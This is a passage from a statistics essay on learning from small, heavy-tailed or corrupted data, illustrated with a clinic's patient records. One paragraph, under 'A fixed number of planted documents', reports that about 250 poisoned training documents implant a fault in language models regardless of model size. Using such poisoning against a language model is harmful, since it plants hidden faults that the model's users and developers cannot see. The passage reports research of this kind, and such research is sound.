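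To use either estimator, the clinic must know σ or an upper limit on it, and 20 records give a poor estimate of σ when 1 patient in 100 accounts for nearly all of it. The 19 stays other than the 105-day one suggest a standard deviation of 1.6 days. Median-of-means does not require σ. According to van Parys and Zwart, a 2022 estimator by Jasper Lee and Paul Valiant matches Catoni's leading constant without requiring σ, but only up to an extra factor that is guaranteed to disappear only as n grows. For all these methods, the clinic must choose the confidence level in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce a proof that no single estimator can achieve bounds of this quality at widely different confidence levels if the variance is known only to be finite.

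### Wrong records and the breakdown point

The statistician Peter Huber modelled wrong records as a mixture. As *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) writes it, the data come from

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of interest, Q is any other distribution, and ε is the rate of contamination. If ε is 5%, about 1 record in 20 comes from Q at every sample size.

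A common measure of resistance to such records is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of arbitrary values that can move an estimate without limit. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives David Donoho and Huber's definition for finite samples, which adds n − h arbitrary values to h good ones, so that the bad fraction is (n − h)/n. One bad value is enough to move the sample mean without limit, so its breakdown point is 5% with 19 good values and 0.1% with 999. The median has a breakdown point of 1/2, which *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) describes as the best possible for any estimator that shifts and stretches along with the data.

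An estimator designed for heavy tails may have a low breakdown point. In the clinic's five blocks, three bad values, each in a different block, can push the middle average anywhere. With 1,000 values in 56 blocks, 28 bad values can do the same, so a clerk who corrupts 5% of the records could ruin the estimate. Catoni explains the difference by where an estimator starts to discount large values. For heavy tails, this threshold depends on the sample size, because a larger sample can tolerate more extreme values. For contamination, it depends on the share of bad records, which does not change as the sample grows.

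An estimator with a high breakdown point, such as the median, can still have some error when records are corrupted, but the error is limited. Suppose the good values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and 10% of the records are wrong and very high. The median of all the records is then the value that 55.6% of the good records lie below, which is 0.14σ too high. With 20 records, random sampling error is typically about 0.28σ, twice the shift caused by the wrong records. With 1,000 records, sampling error falls to about 0.04σ, but the shift is still 0.14σ.

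### An error that no amount of data removes

A fixed share of wrong labels does not always cause a permanent error in the predictor. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes benign noise, which affects all examples in the same way, from adversarial noise. The standard benign model, from Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, flips each label independently with the same probability, below one half. If everyone with a certain reading is ill and the laboratory flips 10% of diagnoses at random, about 90% of the records with that reading will still say "ill", so with enough records the majority will be right.

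The outcome is different if the errors fall where they do the most damage. Leslie Valiant proposed a model of such errors in 1985, and Michael Kearns and Ming Li developed it, calling it malicious noise. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, an adversary who knows the learner and the distribution freely chooses the measurements and label. The adversary represents the worst that could happen, such as a device fault that affects only borderline cases.

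Suppose two rules agree on all patients except the 11.1% whose readings fall in one range. One rule calls these patients ill and the other calls them healthy. With η = 10%, genuine records from this range make up 90% × 11.1% = 10% of the data. The adversary controls another 10% and fills it with records from the same range that have the opposite diagnosis. The clinic then sees about equal numbers of ill and healthy records in the range, whichever rule is right, and more data only brings the split closer to half and half. If the clinic picks one diagnosis for the range, it will misdiagnose 11.1% of its patients if the other rule is right.

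For all but trivial hypothesis classes, an adversary with noise rate η can force an error of η/(1 − η) on any learner that always gives the same answer for the same case. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that such a learner therefore cannot guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε).

Below that limit, learning is possible but can take a lot of data. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* proves that it takes at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where ε is the target error, Δ is how far the noise rate is below the limit, and d is the VC dimension. For straight lines and a target error of 10%, the limit is a noise rate of 9.1%. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 1,300 examples at one percentage point below the limit and 103,000 at a tenth of a point below.

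The permanent error is a result about unlimited data, but it is useful to a clinic with 30 patients, because 30 records from such a source cannot guarantee a lower error if endless records cannot.

### Tossing a coin, and a clean reference sample

A clinic can halve its worst-case error by tossing a coin for each patient in the disputed range. It then misclassifies half of them on average, or 5.6% of all patients, whichever rule is right. Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that ½·η/(1 − η) is the lowest possible error for learners that may randomise in this way.

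Blanc also studies nasty noise, where the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which records to replace. With a noise rate of 10%, the adversary can flip the diagnoses of half the patients in a range that contains 20% of all patients. A fixed answer for that range may be wrong for every patient in it, so a learner that doesn't randomise can't guarantee an error below 20%, twice the noise rate (2η). ERM comes close to this figure with enough data. The true rule disagrees with at most 10% of the records, so ERM's rule does too, but those records may all be genuine, and the rule may also be wrong about the genuine records that the adversary removed, which are at most another 10%. Randomising lowers the best possible guaranteed error to 15%, and to 10% if the learner also knows how patients' measurements are distributed.

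Blanc's method for reaching 10% would take far too long to run. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient version for classes with a finite VC dimension, which reaches an error of η + ε for any chosen ε > 0. The method requires a subroutine that performs ERM and an uncorrupted reference sample of measurements. This sample must come from the same source as the genuine records and be independent of the corrupted ones, but it does not need diagnoses.

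The algorithm uses the reference sample to estimate, for each candidate rule, what fraction of the records someone must have corrupted if that rule were true. It does this by applying the rule to the clean measurements and comparing the result with the records it received. It then looks for a randomised predictor that disagrees with each candidate at a rate no higher than about that candidate's corruption rate. The true rule's corruption rate is at most η, so the predictor's error is at most about η, even though the algorithm never learns which rule is true. Klivans and colleagues find such a predictor in rounds. In each round, the algorithm takes a weighted vote among candidate rules and then adjusts the weights. The final predictor uses one of these votes at random.

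The clinic could collect clean measurements cheaply if the corruption happens later, for instance when staff copy out records. If the measuring device is at fault, new readings will have the same problem. The number of examples required is also large. For straight lines, ε = 10% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 120,000, multiplied by a constant that Klivans and colleagues do not specify. The ERM subroutine may also be too slow for many classes, so Klivans and colleagues give a second algorithm that doesn't use it, for measurements that follow a bell curve or certain other well-behaved distributions.

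### Reversing a finding by dropping 1% of the data

A conclusion can depend on very few records even when none is wrong or extreme. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) ask how far a result can move if one drops the most influential 1% of the data. Trying every subset is impractical. With 400 records and one second per analysis, checking every set of four would take 33 years. So they calculate how the result responds to a slight reduction in each record's weight. They rank the records by this effect, drop those at the top and run the analysis again to confirm the change.

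One of their examples is a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places, and researchers later surveyed winners and losers. In the 23,741 responses, winners did better on all seven measures of health, and for most measures a difference that large had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. Dropping about 0.5% of the responses reversed the direction of most of these effects, and dropping less than 1% made most of them statistically significant in the opposite direction. In one case, leaving out 10 people made a significant effect insignificant.

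In a study of small loans to about 16,500 Mexican households, removing one household changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. The original estimate was not statistically significant, but without 15 of the households, the study would have found a statistically significant gain. Some other results held even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

This could not be seen from the small standard errors in the Medicaid study, because a standard error measures how much the result would vary between random samples of the same size. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas the change from dropping the most influential 1% does not. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by an average of 0.025 standard deviations in 10,000 patients, and the individual changes follow a bell curve. The standard error is 0.01, so the effect is statistically significant at 2.5 standard errors from zero. Removing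 the 100 patients who improved most lowers the average improvement by 0.027 and reverses its sign. With a million patients, the effect is 25 standard errors from zero, and removing the top 1% still reverses it.

Small samples are not necessarily more fragile in this sense. An average over 30 patients must be at least about 0.36 standard deviations from zero to be significant. Dropping one patient can move it by at most 0.19 standard deviations, which is too little to reverse its sign.

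A study is unlikely to lose exactly the 100 patients who improved most, and losing 100 of the 10,000 at random would typically change the average by only 0.001 standard deviations. The measure matters when records go missing for reasons connected with the outcome, or when the people one wants to apply the result to differ slightly from those in the study. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep fragile results but be more cautious about applying them to other populations. Removing outliers does not reliably make results less fragile. In a study of cash payments to poor Mexican families, the researchers had removed very large values from the data on the families' better-off neighbours, but the results for the neighbours were still more fragile than those for the families.

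The same problem occurs in biology. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, examined a comparison of gene activity between healthy and diseased cells. Dropping less than 1% of the cells could change the result for thousands of genes, and dropping a single cell could change it for hundreds.

### A fixed number of planted documents

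A fixed number of bad examples can still harm a language model as its training set grows. Models of contamination usually suggest the opposite, because they measure bad data by its share of the set. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones, and planted documents designed to cause a particular fault. About 250 documents caused it in models of every size, while 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

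The result is consistent with the bounds for malicious noise, because those bounds concern error averaged over all cases, and a fault that appears only in rare circumstances adds almost nothing to that average. A model that can learn a rare pattern from a few hundred examples may still learn it when millions of unrelated documents are added. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Sapir's argument relies on a growing training set to reduce odd examples to a harmless share, but here the share fell by a factor of more than 20 and the fault remained. In smaller experiments, however, continued training on clean text alone gradually weakened a fault of this kind.

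## Limited time to collect data and to compute

In Sapir's 2018 paper, a company gives its data scientists records and a deadline. A deadline can limit both data collection and computation. A clinic may have to choose a treatment before more patients arrive, or it may have plenty of records but too little computing time to find the rule that fits them best. Consistency theorems account for neither limit, because they allow any amount of time for the n-th example to arrive and assume that the learner can carry out whatever computation its definition requires.

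### When the best fit takes too long to find

With 30 patients and two measurements, ERM over straight lines is easy, because a computer can try all 872 ways of splitting the patients almost instantly. With 1,000 patients and ten measurements, flat boundaries can split the patients in about 5 × 10²³ ways, and trying a billion a second would take about 17 million years. Faster methods exist, but if no boundary classifies every patient correctly, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard when the number of measurements can grow. A method that always found it quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

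Valiant's definition of PAC learning therefore requires the learner to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of measurements d, of 1/ε and of 1/δ. Going from 20 measurements to 40 multiplies the running time by eight if it grows as d³, and by about a million if it grows as 2^d.

A learner can sometimes save computing time by using more examples. Suppose the clinic records 20 yes-or-no symptoms, and patients are ill if they match at least one of three patterns, such as "fever and no cough". There are at most 3⁶⁰ such rules, so by the finite-list bound for a perfect fit, about 650 patients are enough for a true risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence. But finding three patterns that fit the records is NP-hard. Every such rule can be rewritten as a checklist with items of the form "fever, or no cough, or a rash", where a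 patient is ill if every item holds. A learner can start with all 64,000 possible items and cross out each one that fails for at least one ill patient in the records. This is fast, but there are far more checklists than three-pattern rules, so the same bound guarantees the same risk and confidence only with about 420,000 patients.

Polynomial time describes how running time grows, so it has the same weakness as other limit results. An algorithm that takes d¹⁰⁰ steps for d measurements runs in polynomial time, but it is infeasible even for two measurements. Exponential time can be fast in practice, as with an algorithm that takes 1.001^d steps for a thousand measurements.

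### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

If time runs out, the clinic has to use a rule f̃ₙ that may fit the records less well than ERM's rule fₙ. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added this shortfall to the usual split of the excess error:

R(f̃ₙ) − R* = [R(f_F) − R*] + [R(fₙ) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̃ₙ) − R(fₙ)].

The three brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. In the example where the best line has a true risk of 12%, suppose ERM's line has 14% and the line the clinic reaches by the deadline has 17%. The estimation error is then 2 percentage points and the optimisation error is 3.

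Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if the number of examples is the limiting factor, and large-scale if computing time is. The clinic with 30 patients has a small-scale problem. *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) restates their advice for a finite data set, which is to make the optimisation error as small as possible because the estimation error is fixed. In a large-scale problem, a more exact fit means using fewer examples or a simpler hypothesis class, so reducing one error may increase another.

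The usual way to fit a large model is gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps meant to reduce the loss. The batch version uses every example at each step, while the stochastic version uses one random example, which takes much less computation but makes each step noisy. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) compares them under a fixed time budget, assuming that the excess error is about 1/n + ε, where n is the number of examples and ε is how far the fit falls short of the best one. The batch method takes time of about n·ln(1/ε), and the stochastic method about 1/ε.

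If there is time to process a million examples, counting repeats, the batch method does best with about 72,000 examples, which it reuses, and its excess error is about 15 millionths. The stochastic method uses a million different examples once each, and its excess error is about 2 millionths. These figures ignore constants. Bottou and Bousquet observe that stochastic methods generalise very well even though they are very poor at optimisation.

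This comparison again describes growth for large n, and the 2016 article warns of "a large gap between asymptotical behavior and practical realities". It cites a one-parameter problem in which overestimating the curvature of the loss leads to steps that shrink too fast. After a billion steps, the parameter is still more than 0.01 from its best value.

### Stopping early on purpose

The optimisation error can be negative, because the rule that best fits the records is usually not the best rule for new patients. Stopping before reaching the best fit may therefore lower the true risk.

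For squared error, Novikov describes training as a set of separate processes, one for each direction in which the parameters can move. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the remaining distance to the best fit by 1 − ηλ. If the parameters start at zero, the share learned after t steps is

1 − (1 − ηλ)^t.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. After 220 steps, the learner has covered almost all the distance in the first direction but only 20% in the second. It needs about 5,000 steps to cover 99% of the distance in the second.

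Low curvature in a direction means that the measurements vary little along it, so the sample contains little evidence about the parameter in that direction. Suppose the parameter's true value is 1, and the value that best fits the sample is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Training from zero all the way to the best fit gives an average squared error of 4. Stopping 20% of the way there gives 0.8² + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is also lower than the error of 1 from leaving the parameter at zero.

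Early stopping is therefore a form of regularisation, which makes a learner fit its training data less closely so that it does better on new cases. A more familiar form penalises large parameters with strength α, and the learner then covers a share λ/(λ + α) of each distance. With α = 1/(ηt), which is 0.045 here, the shares are 96% and 18%, close to the result of stopping after 220 steps.

The best time to stop depends on the size of the random error, which the clinic does not know. It can track the error on held-out patients, but that leaves fewer patients to train on. Whether stopping early helps also depends on the data set. Belanich and Ortiz show that AdaBoost's test error on a heart disease data set rose for about the first 5,000 rounds and then levelled off. On a data set of letters, however, a combination of 1,000 trees did better than a combination of 10, and the test error kept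 falling after the training error had reached zero.

### Language models with fixed text and growing compute

Developers of language models used to treat text as unlimited and computing as scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computing used for pre-training, the initial training on general text, grows fourfold. The obvious response is to train on the same text several times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the best-known early result, from 2023, that about four passes over the text are nearly as good as fresh text, that more passes give useful gains up to about 16, and that the gains stop at about 40.

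Kim and colleagues fixed the training set at 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on computing. With standard settings, loss on new text rose after too many passes over the training set, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the parameters a little at every step. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. After this tuning, loss fell steadily as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models reduced it further.

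| Training on 200 million tokens | Loss | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, best model | 3.75 | 43 |
| Tuned weight decay, model size growing without end | 3.43 | 31 |
| Average of ever more models with 300 million parameters | 3.27 | 26 |
| Average of ever more models of ever larger size | 3.17 | 24 |

The last three rows are limits as computing grows without end and n stays fixed, whereas consistency is about n growing without end. These limits come from curves fitted to a few model sizes, so they are less certain than measurements. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. It would need 3.75 times as much to match their best measured result, an average of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated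 by eight others of its size, kept 83% of the improvement from averaging the eight, so the gain does not require a huge final model.

Weak regularisation can also distort comparisons between methods. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, beat ordinary models when text is scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this with 100 million tokens, getting a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. Strong weight decay lowered these to 3.48 and 3.42 respectively, so most of the apparent advantage came from poor settings for the ordinary models. Adding some masking to a well-regularised ordinary model still helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

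Researchers disagree about how to divide extra computing between larger models and more passes over the same data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models and fitted a formula that penalizes repetition more in larger models. They then used it to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing. The resulting model had 2.2 billion parameters, made 3 passes, and was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17.7 equally likely tokens. When they used a formula that treats repeated text as new, the model had 700 million parameters and made 10 passes, and the equivalent number of tokens was 20.4.

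In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a token was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one on the second pass. The best number of passes over a fixed text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. For 500 million tokens, their formula puts the lowest loss at only 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and predicts that more computing would make the model worse. Lovelace and colleagues, however, still got gains from models many times larger on the same amount of text. Chai and Xiong used the same training settings throughout, and Kim and colleagues found that such a limit can disappear when the weight decay is tuned for each model size. The point at which extra computing stops helping therefore depends on the training method as well as the text.

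The advice also changes when a deadline limits training. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, treats the number of processors and the available time as separate limits. A model can process many passages of text at each step, which uses more processors at once, or take more steps with fewer passages each. Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on a billion tokens. Without a deadline, 64 passages per step gave a loss of 2.98 and 512 gave 3.12, probably because the noise in small steps acts as regularisation. Large steps on 64 processors did best when there was time for about 8,000 steps, but smaller steps on 16 processors reached a lower loss when there was time for 32,000.

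Adding processors does not always shorten training, because each step can start only after the previous one finishes. Min extrapolates that the best training run for a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take 22.6 years on 6,144 processors. This extrapolation goes far beyond the measured sizes, and Min offers it only as an illustration.

### Choosing a treatment after five patients

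When a decision is due before more data arrive, extra computing does not help. The clinic needs a way to compare decision rules at the sample size it has. Abraham Wald developed one, statistical decision theory, in the 1930s and 1940s. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) describes the method. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world. A rule assigns an action to every possible sample. For each state, the decision maker calculates the rule's average loss over all samples of the actual size, without letting the sample size go to infinity.

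Suppose 50% of patients recover with a clinic's old treatment. Five patients have tried a new one, whose recovery rate p could be anything. The clinic must choose a treatment for all future patients, and it considers rules of the form "adopt the new treatment if at least k of the five recover". If p is 65%, at least three of the five recover 76% of the time, so with k = 3 the clinic wrongly keeps the old treatment 24% of the time. Each time it does, the recovery rate of future patients is 15 percentage points lower than it could have been, which makes the average loss 3.5 points.

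A rule's regret in a state is its average loss compared with the best action in that state. A rule that does well in one state may do badly in another, so Wald's theory needs a criterion to choose between rules. The minimax criterion selects the rule with the best result in its worst state. The minimax-regret criterion, which Leonard Savage suggested in 1951, selects the rule whose largest regret is lowest.

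| Adopt the new treatment if | Lowest average recovery rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| never | 50% | 50 points |
| all 5 recover | 49.9% | 20 points |
| at least 4 recover | 49.1% | 9.5 points |
| at least 3 recover | 46.5% | 3.5 points |

Under minimax, the clinic would never adopt the new treatment, whatever the five patients show, because it might be worse than the old one. Under minimax regret, the clinic would adopt it if a majority of the five recovered. Averaging over the states, a third criterion, gives the same majority rule if the clinic considers all recovery rates equally likely. A conventional significance test at the 5% level would require all five to recover, because four or more would recover 19% of the time even if the new treatment were no better than the old. The test guards well against adopting a worse treatment, but its largest regret is almost six times that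 of the majority rule.

The largest regret is 6.3 points with a single patient and about 1.6 with 29. These figures assume that the trial patients are a random draw from future patients. Dominitz and Manski consider it particularly important that the list of states can include populations different from the one sampled. If the recovery rate of future patients may differ from the trial's by up to 10 points, the majority rule's largest regret with five patients rises to 6.4 points. No rule can bring it below 5 points, however many patients join the trial, because a trial rate of exactly 50% is compatible with a future rate of 40% or 60%, and the clinic cannot tell which.

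### Rating prediction methods by regret

Dominitz and Manski want Wald's theory to replace the usual ways of evaluating predictors. One is cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and, for each part, trains a predictor on the rest and tests it on that part. Another is a public contest, in which competitors receive the same training data and a referee scores their predictors on hidden test data. Dominitz and Manski object that such scores depend on the particular training sample and test data, and don't show in general how the method would do with another sample or population. Wald's theory averages a method's performance over all the training samples it might receive, and does so for every population on the list.

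For a prediction with two possible answers, the calculation resembles the one for treatments. Suppose a share θ of patients are ill, and that over all possible samples a method predicts "ill" with probability a. Its regret in error rate is

a(1 − θ) + θ(1 − a) − min(θ, 1 − θ).

For a majority vote among five patients, this is never more than 7.1 points. Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed rule allows a gap of 61 points between empirical and true risk at n = 5, so Wald's calculation can be informative when a general-purpose bound is not. But it describes the method's average performance, so a clinic that already has a rule and wants to know that rule's error on similar patients can learn more from a held-out test.

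Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that their approach often takes a lot of computing. Finding the majority vote's largest regret is easy because it involves only one unknown number, θ. If the clinic uses 20,000 possible pairs of readings, each pair may have its own share of ill patients, and the search covers 20,000 unknown numbers. Researchers can find only approximate answers to most such problems. They also need to restrict the possible states, however much they can compute. If any share is possible for any pair, then by the no-free-lunch argument, every method trained on 30 patients has a largest regret of almost 50 points. Dominitz and Manski leave the choice of restrictions to the researcher, and call on machine learning researchers to help extend the range of solvable problems.

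### Checking until the result looks good

The treatment calculation fixes the number of patients in advance. In practice, a clinic may check the results after every few patients and stop as soon as the new treatment seems better. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, because a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of one at each check. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that, for data that follow a bell curve, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with 5 equally spaced checks, 19% with 10 and 37% with 100. The chance approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

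The clinic could plan to check the data a fixed number of times and use a stricter test each time, but it may not know when it will have to decide. Anytime-valid inference gives guarantees that hold at all sample sizes at once, so the clinic can check whenever it likes and stop for any reason.

One version works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets 40% of the current money, at even odds, that the next patient will recover with the new treatment. Each recovery multiplies the money by 1.4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.6. If the new treatment is no better than the old, with a recovery rate of at most 50%, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most $1 on average at any time. A gambler who stops on reaching $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of getting there, because a higher chance would raise the average above $1. So the clinic can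 declare the new treatment better as soon as the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the trial lasts. Jean Ville proved the general inequality behind this in 1939.

This protection can require more patients. If every patient recovers, the gambler needs nine to reach $20, while five are enough for a single test with a fixed sample size. If the true recovery rate is 70%, the gambler reaches $20 after 36 to 41 patients on average. An ordinary test with a fixed sample of about 40 patients has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The gambler is certain to detect it eventually, but sometimes only after many more patients.

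The same idea gives intervals that remain valid after every patient. For each possible recovery rate, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against that rate, dividing the dollar evenly among strategies suited to each alternative rate. The interval consists of the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. After 27 recoveries in 30 patients, it runs from 65.1% to 99.2%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower, from 73.5% to 97.9%, but it is valid only if the clinic fixed the number of patients at 30 in advance. If the clinic must decide after 12 patients instead, it can use the betting interval it has then. The 95% guarantee covers one treatment and one outcome, so a clinic that follows ten treatments and reports the best must still allow for having tried ten.

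## Assumptions that take the place of data

A clinic can test a rule on new patients without assuming anything about how diagnoses depend on measurements. But by the no-free-lunch theorem, no method can learn a good rule from 30 patients under every distribution, so a learner that succeeds on a small sample succeeds partly because of assumptions that someone built into it.

### What thirty records leave open

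According to the theorem, for any learner, sample size n and margin ε, there is a distribution on which some predictor makes no mistakes but the learner's average true risk is at least 50% − ε.

The proof generalises the earlier example of 30,000 cases labelled by coin toss. If there are N equally common kinds of patient and the learner has n records, its error averaged over all possible labellings is at least ½(1 − n/N), so its error on at least one labelling must be that high. For a fixed n, this bound approaches 50% as N grows. Yet another learner, which ignores its records and always returns that labelling, makes no mistakes on it.

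We can also count the missing information. If the clinic rounds its readings to 20,000 possible pairs, and each pair always goes with the same diagnosis, a complete rule consists of 20,000 yes-or-no answers. Thirty records supply at most 30 of them. If any labelling is possible, even a rule that is right for only 90% of the pairs takes the equivalent of about 10,600 answers to specify. The rest must come from inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some predictors to others before seeing data. Considering only straight lines is one such bias, and the order in which structural risk minimisation ranks its classes is another.

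The i.i.d. assumption is not enough, because the bad distributions in the theorem all produce i.i.d. examples. Sterkenburg likens the i.i.d. assumption to the assumption that nature is uniform, which philosophers have long discussed as a basis for induction, but adds that the problem of induction remains.

David Wolpert proved a related theorem in 1996. Averaged over all labellings, every learner does equally well on unseen cases. Picking the winner of a cross-validation is therefore no better, on this average, than picking the loser. But the average gives every labelling equal weight, and nearly all labellings look like coin tosses, while the theorem gives no reason to think that diseases do. A test would also expose such a labelling, because a rule with a true risk of 50% has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 30 new patients in a row right. A test can therefore show the clinic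 that its assumptions have failed, although it can't supply better ones.

### Smoothness, and what each extra measurement costs

The most common assumption is smoothness, meaning that patients with similar measurements have similar chances of being ill. Nearest neighbours depends on it, and so does Sapir's alternative to the statistical theory. To state it exactly, scale every measurement to run from 0 to 1 and let η(x) be the chance of illness at measurements x. The smoothness constant c limits how fast this chance can change:

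|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ c · (distance between x and x′).

For a learner that copies the single nearest neighbour, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that on every distribution that meets this condition, with d measurements,

average true risk ≤ 2R* + 4c√d · n^(−1/(d+1)).

The term 2R* comes from copying a single diagnosis. The other term shrinks as more records bring the nearest neighbour closer. For c = 1, it falls to 0.1 when n = (40√d)^(d+1).

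| Measurements | Records needed for an error term of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 181,000 |
| 3 | 23 million |
| 5 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

If we divide each measurement into ten intervals, two measurements make 100 boxes and ten make 10 billion. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. A new patient has a close neighbour only if some record lies in the same box or a nearby one.

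The proof overstates how many records are needed. If patients are spread evenly over two measurements, the nearest of 30 records is on average only about 0.1 away, so 30 records rather than 181,000 are enough to bring the error term down to about 0.1. With ten measurements, however, an average distance of 0.1 still takes more than 2 billion records.

A cleverer learner cannot avoid the problem if it assumes only smoothness. Suppose c is 9, and patients occur only at the points of a grid with ten points along each measurement. Neighbouring points are 1/9 apart, so the chance of illness may jump from 0 to 1 between them. Every labelling of the grid is therefore allowed, and the no-free-lunch argument applies to its 10^d points. With ten measurements, the grid has 10 billion points, so a learner with 5 billion records has records of at most half of them, and its average error is at least 25%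 on some labelling.

Stronger assumptions reduce the number of records needed. In estimating a smooth curve, the best achievable squared error falls as n^(−2s/(2s+d)), where n is the number of records, d is the number of measurements in each record, and s is roughly the number of times the curve can be differentiated. Ignoring constants, reaching a squared error of 0.01 with ten measurements per record takes 10¹² records if s = 1 but only 1,000 if s = 10. The constants can be large, and a clinic has no direct way to check that a disease follows a curve that smooth.

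Smoothness can also be the wrong assumption. The chart of two measurements might be a checkerboard with eight squares on each side, where patients are ill on the black squares and healthy on the white ones. The table compares the approximate error of nearest neighbours after 30 records with that of a learner that assumes exactly this board and uses its records only to decide which colour means "ill". The errors are for patients spread evenly over the chart, ignoring effects at its edges.

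| Learner | One straight boundary through the middle | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 6% | 49% |
| Assumes the checkerboard | 50% | 0% |

With 30 records for 64 squares, the nearest neighbour usually lies in another square, so its colour is a nearly random guess. The error falls to 15% with 1,000 records and 5% with 10,000, so nearest neighbours does learn the board given enough data. The learner that assumes a checkerboard needs only one record. Thirty records would also be plenty to tell which learner suits the data, since the checkerboard rule would fit either all of them or about half. But the clinic can only test that rule if it has thought of checkerboards.

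### A prior, measured in coin tosses

Bayesian statistics expresses inductive bias as probabilities. Before seeing the data, one gives each hypothesis a probability, and together these form the prior. One then multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a coin lands heads in 4 of 5 tosses, and two people estimate the chance of heads on the next toss. The first starts with a flat prior, in which every chance of heads from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Updating this prior on the tosses gives (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 71%, as if the person had already seen one head and one tail. The second expects coins to be nearly fair and starts with a prior equivalent to having seen 50 heads and 50 tails, which gives (4 + 50)/(5 + 100) = 51%.

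| Heads | Flat prior | Nearly fair prior |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 71% | 51% |
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 75% |
| 4,000 of 5,000 | 80% | 79% |

Estimates from the two priors converge as the number of tosses grows, but after five tosses the prior accounts for most of the difference between a bold answer and a cautious one. If the coin is fair, estimates from five tosses are typically off by 16 percentage points with the flat prior and by 1 point with the other. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the typical error is 15 points with the flat prior and 29 with the other.

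If the world draws its coins according to the prior, no method has a lower average squared error than the Bayesian one, at n = 5 or any other sample size. That average is taken over all the coins in the prior, so another method may do better on a particular coin. The no-free-lunch theorem describes what happens under a prior that gives every labelling the same weight. Under that prior, the records never change the 50% chance that an unseen kind of patient is ill.

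### Learning the prior from synthetic tables

Few clinics could write down a sensible prior for a table with a dozen measurements, some irrelevant and some missing. The essay *Small Data* argues that people cope with sparse data by using what they know from other problems, and that neural networks cannot, in general, learn from small data because their priors are deliberately weak. A reader objected that the design of a network is itself a prior. Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns all over an image, can represent fewer functions than large general-purpose networks, but learn to classify images much better from the same examples.

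Researchers have since trained neural networks to do what the essay said they could not. *TabPFN* (2022) introduced a network that makes predictions for small tables after training on artificial ones. The approach became widely known through a later version, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025).

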